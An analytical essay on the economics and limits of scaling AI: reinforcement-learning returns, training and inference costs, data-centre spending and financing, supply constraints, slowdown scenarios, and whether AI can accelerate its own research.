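In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. In a common version, described by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores +0.75 and becomes more likely, and each wrong one scores −0.25 and becomes less likely.

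When all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85 per cent of the time. At 0.1 per cent, it will fail all 16 attempts 98 per cent of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve occasionally. Problems that are too easy also waste compute, and Khatri and colleagues drop any that the model has solved in at least 90 per cent of its attempts.

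Reinforcement learning for language models needs a pretrained model to start from. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing itself, without any record of human games. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, consider this approach impractical for language models because the number of possible outputs is enormous and an untrained model would almost never earn a reward.

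The marks are new information because they depend on what the model has just tried, but they provide little of it. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, even when the attempt runs to more than 10,000 tokens. There can also be too few problems. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 mathematics problems, so using more compute meant repeating the same problems, though with fresh attempts each time.

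Researchers still dispute whether the model learns new ways to reason or only uses its existing ones more often. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by training open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. They gave one of these models 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. Training reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts.

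Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model uses 1 per cent of the time has an 85 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also gave each model 1,024 attempts at each problem. On most mathematics tests, the trained model solved fewer problems within those attempts than the original did, although it was more likely to succeed on a single attempt. On BoxNet, a task that the original model rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. Cheng and colleagues show that training could produce both results just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has.

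Chess gives clearer evidence, because an engine can judge every move. Shen and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, this mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never played, though it strengthened some wrong moves as well. A model whose chance of playing a correct move rises from one in a thousand to one in two has in practice gained a new ability, even if it could technically play the move before.

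### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute C. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R on held-out problems of the same kind:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The best recipe had a B of about 2, so a run that uses ten times C_mid achieves 99 per cent of its possible gain. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

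The ceiling depends on the method and the model. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 for one recipe, and a larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the compute. Reaching the ceiling in one experiment therefore does not mean that reinforcement learning as a whole has saturated. *How to scale RL*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out that these curves also differ greatly from the scaling laws of pretraining. The curves predict the final result of a run on one starting model from its early results, but not how that result changes with the model and the data.

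Later studies often fit a simpler rule, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Microsoft AI reports such gains over thousands of training steps. Meta reports them for Muse Spark on its training problems, along with steady improvement on tasks the model had not seen. Both companies are describing their own products. Steady gains are also weak evidence about future ones, because the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when scores are plotted against the logarithm of compute. Cheng and colleagues fitted both rules to two runs and then continued training to nearly twice the compute. One run stayed close to the straight line, but the other, trained on mathematics and code together, flattened out. The predictions held up well for mathematics and less well for coding and planning.

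Pretraining also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Shen and colleagues tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and found that the loss after pretraining predicted performance after reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute brought a larger gain when the model had pretrained on more tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) likewise finds that, among models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones do better at equal compute. In chess, however, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. A shortage of text would therefore make reinforcement learning more attractive while reducing the gains from it.

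### Are the returns poor?

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor. He starts from two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think with raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, he estimates, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, shows the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent with a 10,000-fold increase. Straight-line readings of the o1 and o3 training charts give factors of roughly 4,000 and 7,000 for the 20 to 80 per cent gain, so Ord's estimate is on the high side, but the returns are poor either way.

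Ord then compares this with the hundredfold increases in pretraining compute between successive GPT models. Earlier estimates suggest that each increase improved performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much compute for thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same improvement, so matching one of those gains would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

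Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning still seemed to add little to total training compute because it started from almost none. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. When reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further scaling required much more compute.

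Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit comes from enabling models to use longer outputs well, but is cautious about the factor of 10,000, which is based on slopes read from a few points on a company's charts. Better methods can also make the curve much steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and has probably improved its methods since. Much of the later effort also went into new kinds of task, so a curve for one mathematics test shows only part of the gain.

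Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which no longer holds given the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. His forecast for reinforcement learning may have held up better. Kinniment and colleagues at METR think OpenAI's gains in 2026 may have come less from better use of long outputs and more from pretraining, as one would expect if the easy gains from reinforcement learning were running out. Their explanation is tentative, and the same shift would be expected if OpenAI had simply moved compute and researchers back to pretraining.

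## What each further gain costs

On the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much training compute. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, is a useful baseline for estimating what that would cost. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, training the model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 72 days. That is 27.6 million chip-hours.

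### The price of the next halving

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt (GW) of power costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. Assuming the upfront cost is spread over five years, the total is $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, or roughly 900,000 per gigawatt. One H100's worth of computing then costs about $1.08 an hour, and repeating the Llama run would cost about $30 million. These figures leave out staff, failed runs and the chip owner's profit.

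| Target | Training compute (operations) | Cost at today's prices | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 12,000 |
| Reducible loss halved once | 2 × 10²⁷ | $1.5 billion | 560,000 |
| Halved twice | 10²⁹ | $71 billion | 27 million |
| Halved three times | 5 × 10³⁰ | $3.5 trillion | 1.3 billion |

Several companies can afford one halving, and individual data centres are already large enough for it. Epoch AI lists Meta's Prometheus data centre at the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in May 2026. Two halvings would take more chips than the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI estimates the world had at the end of 2025. At the Chinchilla ratio, they would also take nearly twice as much text as Epoch estimates is usable. So money, chips and text would all become scarce at about the same step. The table assumes that chips and methods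 stop improving, and that constants fitted to DeepMind's small models of 2022 still apply.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Their figures include only the share of the hardware's working life that each run used up. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the total. If this trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a 50-fold rise in spending would take about four and a half years.

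Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, says training costs rise much faster, about fivefold a year, and attributes the figure to Epoch AI. He may have mistaken a compute figure for a cost figure, since Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Cost grows more slowly because each new generation of chips does more work per dollar.

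### Who pays

Recent figures cover companies' total compute spending, because developers no longer disclose the cost of individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

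Both companies rent most of their chips, so others have to build the data centres first. The four largest builders spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table combines Fitzgerald's record of their plans with Financial Times cash-flow figures relayed by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending.

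| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over in the same quarter. Investors reacted badly to the results, and the market value of the big technology companies fell by almost $900 billion. Only part of this spending pays for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses.

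Lenders have begun to cover the gap between AI developers' revenue and the cost of what they want to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal, which buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the $30 billion pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5 per cent and is repaid last. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on compute. But the deals depend on suppliers who profit from the expansion, so a fall in demand would hurt borrowers and guarantors at the same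 time.

### Experiments, attempts and users

The final training run is a small part of what a model costs. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and development. Most of the research and development spending was on experiments and models that OpenAI did not release. A developer planning the $1.5 billion run in the table above would therefore probably spend several times that amount in total.

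Reinforcement learning requires additional compute that grows with the size of the model, because the model has to generate every attempt at a problem. Sixteen attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to 160,000 tokens per problem. A model with twice as many active parameters needs about twice the compute to generate them.

A model also uses compute every time it answers a user. Processing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so running a model takes as much compute as training it did once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it would need to process about 45 trillion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's claim that it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens would take about ten and a half hours. Google spreads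 this traffic over several models, but a popular model can still reach that total within days.

Writing text also uses chips less efficiently than training. Epoch analyzed Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. For each new token, the rack has to move all the parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory to the processors, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. Users can share this step, so the time per user falls until about 870 people are using the rack at once, when arithmetic becomes the limit. The rack also has to reread a stored record of each conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of these recent Nvidia chips could write 20 billion tokens a second in reply to inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for inputs of 128,000 tokens, a length that software agents often need.

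These running costs are the main reason developers overtrain small models. Based on the corrected Chinchilla constants, the table lists smaller models that reach the same loss as Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Compute per token when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 1.3 | 0.5 |
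| 17.5 billion | 30 trillion | 5.3 | 0.25 |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes 30 per cent more compute to train than Chinchilla and half as much to run. Its total compute falls below Chinchilla's after about 2.6 trillion tokens of use, which Google processes in some 35 minutes. But it needs 2.6 times as much training text as Chinchilla, and the model a quarter of Chinchilla's size needs 21 times as much.

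Architectures have also changed to reduce cost. Kimi K2.6 uses a form of attention that compresses the stored record of the conversation. This takes roughly four times as many attention operations but moves much less data, and moving data is the slower part of generating text. Like mixture-of-experts, it cuts costs without building in any assumption about language.

### Power, chips, data and delay

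In a 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow on its own.

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
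| Text, images, video and audio | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | Does not apply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delay arises because a network computes its layers in order, so each training step takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra text improves the step very little.

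Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips. Such a run would be 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1's. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. Power would still rise about 200-fold, from Llama's 27 megawatts to roughly 6 gigawatts.

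Construction has since gone faster than the study projected. It forecast that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres worldwide reached 29.6 GW by the end of 2025. The gap in timing is large, but the two figures cover different areas, and HAI's estimate uses Epoch's own chip data, so it is not an independent check.

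Individual sites have grown just as quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* had given late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion. If the site opens on the new schedule, a 300-day run there with the simpler arithmetic, at the Llama run's efficiency, would come to about 8 × 10²⁸ operations, which is within a factor of three of Epoch's figure for 2030, two years early.

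Chip supply looks like a tighter constraint than power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that chip production in 2025 was limited by fast memory and by advanced packaging, which joins processors to that memory, as the 2024 study had predicted. Memory now makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, although the price of computing power normally falls. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs that grow fourfold a year therefore take a rising share of each year's chips.

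Outsiders can check the growth in the size of training runs only up to 2025. Mohri and colleagues cite 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest runs, which is about what fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release would give by mid-2025. No known run has come near the limit set by communication delay.

### When a model is good enough

Even if developers can build much larger models, customers may not want to pay for them. Raffel compares language models to airliners, an analogy he takes from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. In the 1960s, airliners had been getting faster for years, and Boeing treated the 747 as a sideline to its planned supersonic jet. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic flight was not worth the extra cost and noise. Raffel thinks the same could happen with language models, since they already help with many ordinary tasks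 and each improvement costs far more than the last. He gives the example of the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small display bug. Fable built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

The rising price of test results gives his argument some support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares the best score on a benchmark with the best score from models that cost less than a set amount to test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, progress among the cheaper models has levelled off. The best scores rose 48 per cent faster before adjusting for the cost of each test run than after, so much of the apparent progress came from spending more on each answer. The difference was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified,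 a test of fixing software bugs, at 12 per cent, and on AIME, at 14 per cent. On both, models with small budgets improved about as fast as the rest.

Cheaper models also catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models with openly published parameters have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Raffel adds that people now run useful coding models on modest home computers. A developer that spends billions on a new model may therefore have only a few months before customers can get something similar for much less.

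But customers are also paying more. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. They link much of the increase to coding agents, which became good enough for wide use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If demand had levelled off, a better model would not have led to such a jump. However, revenue can also rise as more people adopt an existing model, and You and Bye expect it would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. The figures also slightly overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share.

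The cost of a given ability also falls quickly, unlike the cost of supersonic flight. Raffel cites Epoch's estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, and Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar grows about 30 per cent a year. If both trends last and apply to loss as well as test scores, the cost of the same result falls by a factor of about 3.7 each year. The halving that costs $1.5 billion today would cost $30 million in about three years. Raffel would rather see developers use the efficiency gains to shrink models that are already good enough.

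Raffel's argument is weakest for hard tasks, where a failed attempt takes up someone's time. Suppose an engineer spends $50 worth of time checking each attempt at a hard task (all these figures are invented). A small model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 5 per cent of the time would cost $1,020 per success, including checking. A frontier model that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 60 per cent of the time would cost about $117. On an easy task that needs $1 of checking and that both models get right 95 per cent of the time, the small model would cost about $2 per success and the frontier model about $22. Better tools could raise the small model's success rate on hard tasks, as Raffel proposes, but they would probably help the frontier model too.

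Spending by expert users fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, though the researchers don't pay market price for them. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens across the industry is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. It expects the best models to become more expensive for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Ordinary use could then settle on cheap models, as Raffel expects, while a smaller group of customers pays for further scaling. Their payments would have to keep pace with compute bills that grow three- or fourfold a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at a reported $65 billion a year at the end of July 2026, and its compute spending at close to $40 billion a year over the following months.

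## Conditions that would slow progress

Spending is only one of three sources of growth in effective compute. Better chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms and training data bring a model to the same performance with fewer operations. The yearly growth factors multiply, so the growth rates, measured as logarithms, add up:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending + growth in hardware performance per dollar + growth in algorithmic and data efficiency

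### Four cases

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and that computing per dollar grows about 1.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency gains vary more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists one study's estimate of a threefold yearly gain for pretraining, while another study found 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Estimates that also count post-training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold.

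The table starts with values of 3 for spending, 1.3 for hardware and 3 for efficiency, then lowers some of them. Its results are illustrative. The last column uses the corrected Chinchilla constants, under which halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much effective compute.

| Case | Spending | Hardware per dollar | Efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to halve the reducible loss |
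|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 11.7-fold | 1.6 years |
| Spending follows revenue, whose growth drops to 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3 | 5.9-fold | 2.2 years |
| Text runs out and substitutes fail | 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.5-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the fourth | About 6 years |
| Spending slows, and efficiency gains slow with it | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.3-fold | 3.2 years |

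The top row overstates how fast models have grown, because developers do not put every extra dollar into training runs. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023, and fourfold growth each year would have raised that to 1.3 × 10²⁷ by 2026. Much of the extra compute went to experiments and to serving users instead.

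### If spending slows

Tying spending to revenue would not slow progress yet. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which matches the growth in OpenAI's compute spending. The table therefore covers a case in which revenue growth also falls, and effective compute still grows nearly sixfold a year. Even if spending stopped growing, better chips and methods would multiply effective compute by 3.9 each year. Slower spending alone would delay progress but not end it, as long as efficiency kept improving at the same pace.

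Investors could delay the slowdown, since developers still pay for much of their compute with outside money. But funding does not guarantee that data centres get built. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

The earliest sign of a slowdown would be a cut in the capital spending plans that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft update every quarter. The cut would come well before any effect on models, because a large data center takes a year or more to build. The change would next appear in Epoch AI's count of new chips.

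### If text runs out

The exhausted-text scenario assumes that the supply of text stops growing while spending continues, so developers put all their extra compute into parameters. It also assumes that gains from better data stop. Patel and Han attributed about two-thirds of recent efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to data, so without better data a threefold gain would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

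Progress would hardly change at first, but as parameters grew, the loss would approach the plateau set by the fixed amount of text. The yearly growth in effective compute would fall from 4.5-fold to 2.8, 1.9 and then 1.5. With these constants, the total gain can never exceed the gain from a 56-fold increase in effective compute with enough text, which is somewhat less than the hundredfold that Villalobos and colleagues calculated. A text shortage alone could therefore stall pretraining, but it would take several years.

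Researchers disagree about whether better methods would make up for a data shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as more data, so a shortage need not limit progress. They also cite Beren Millidge (2025), who argues that most algorithmic progress consists of better data, in which case a shortage would slow efficiency gains too. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining data gives a one-time boost. They see more room for growth in post-training data, partly because AI systems could help design reinforcement learning tasks.

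A text shortage would show up in pretraining loss before it showed up in test scores, because reinforcement learning can raise scores without improving the base model. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported by IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 had a loss of 0.902. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index rose from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3.

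The change could be visible within months. At the faster of the two rates that Cotra and Denain fitted, OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.065 in five months, and at the slower one by only 0.009. But a flat loss would be a sign of the change only if training compute were growing, because the loss was also nearly flat while OpenAI was not making its main models larger. OpenAI publishes the loss but not the compute. If Epoch's index kept rising while the loss stayed flat, substitutes would be working, at least for the abilities that the index tests.

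Some slowdowns are deliberate. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Developers can end such pauses when they choose, whereas a shortage of text, chips or money would hold them back regardless. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a slowdown is deliberate or forced. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is sceptical of Anthropic's motives, points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the delay.

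### If experiments run short of compute

Better algorithms come from experiments, which used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If spending slows, experiments slow too, and the efficiency gains that were supposed to make up for the slower spending may also slow.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Under these assumptions, the long-run growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. The last row of the table applies this rule. Cutting annual spending growth from 3-fold to 1.5-fold lowers compute growth from 3.9-fold to 1.95-fold, which is about half the growth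 rate on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency growth also halves on that scale, from 3-fold to 1.7-fold. Effective compute then grows 3.3-fold a year, compared with 5.9-fold if efficiency growth had stayed at 3-fold.

This dependence would not cause a slowdown while compute for experiments kept growing, but it would roughly double the effect of slower growth in spending. Developers could also cause a slowdown by moving chips from experiments to serving customers. Adding human researchers would offset little of the slowdown. When Whitfill and colleagues include staff in their model, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without staff.

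Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each use the same training methods across model sizes. Doubling the training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 per cent, and one slope fitted both families well over roughly four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same text as its smaller ones. The fit improved after they adjusted for this.

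They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which grow at roughly the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, an AI model that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. If returns to compute diminish as the top of the Llama and Qwen curves suggests, even week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability are delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast.

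Whitfill and colleagues' projected dates already look too late, because they started from a doubling time of seven months and time horizons have since doubled about every five. Their main result, that horizons slow in proportion to compute, could still hold, but it assumes that AI systems won't do enough research to make up for scarce chips. METR expected a milder effect in its original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with developers compensating for part of a compute slowdown by investing more in algorithms.

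A related problem is that many algorithmic improvements help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by either T or algorithmic quality A, whichever is smaller. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute.

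Outsiders would probably notice a slowdown in efficiency later than a slowdown in spending or pretraining loss. Cunningham and colleagues cite one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. It covers only small models, so it could keep improving after frontier progress had slowed. To measure efficiency in frontier models, researchers need to know how much compute went into training, and such data have been scarce since 2024. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold yearly progress, with a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

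Toby Ord, who had argued that reinforcement learning had only one or two cheap jumps left, also expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his work. OpenAI's faster pretraining progress in 2026 could delay this.

### Can AI systems do enough of the research?

All four cases leave out the possibility that AI systems speed up the research itself. In OpenAI's November 2026 post on perplexity, Pachocki forecasts sudden advances in pretraining, and his forecast depends on this possibility. According to Free Press Journal, he expects such advances because simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years.

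Offsetting a spending slowdown would take a great many such ideas. If spending grew only 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow sixfold a year instead of threefold to keep effective compute growing 11.7-fold a year.

The best evidence that AI can speed up research this much comes from Anthropic, where METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI could account for about 80 per cent of that acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20 per cent without AI. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up mainly because it was catching up on large-scale reinforcement learning, AI contributed much less.

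Cunningham and colleagues test a stronger claim, that AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency grows for each increase in research effort. They use 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. How much research effort grows when models become more capable, which is the least certain of the three.
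3. How much capability grows with efficiency. They use 6.5, measuring capability in points on Epoch's index.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires one extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's researchers 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude after a rise of 16 points since early 2025, or about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

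The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one estimate for all of training, while research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent and the engineers' figure exceeds it. But if research effort is growing more than threefold a year, the threshold rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

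AI can still help offset a slowdown if it fails this test. With the engineers' figure, the product is about 0.56, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models good enough to produce another 0.56 per cent, which leads to another 0.32 per cent, and so on until the total reaches about 2.3 per cent. The same loop also magnifies losses. Models trained on less compute are less capable at research, so a slowdown in chips would reduce the help developers get from AI.

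Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more pessimistic. In a September 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he accepts that better data could change this. He points out that even on research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time.

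His October post measures diminishing returns inside OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold but experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and Naam calculates that doubling output would then take 1,024 times the input. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The two numbers measure different things, since many tokens go to work other than starting experiments, and one well-chosen experiment can be worth more than several poor ones. The OpenAI figures are consistent with the idea that chips limit experiments more than labour does.

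Naam also argues that running more agents in parallel mostly helps solve many problems faster and helps much less with the hardest ones. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. This shows that a large group can solve a very hard problem, but not how much each added agent contributed.

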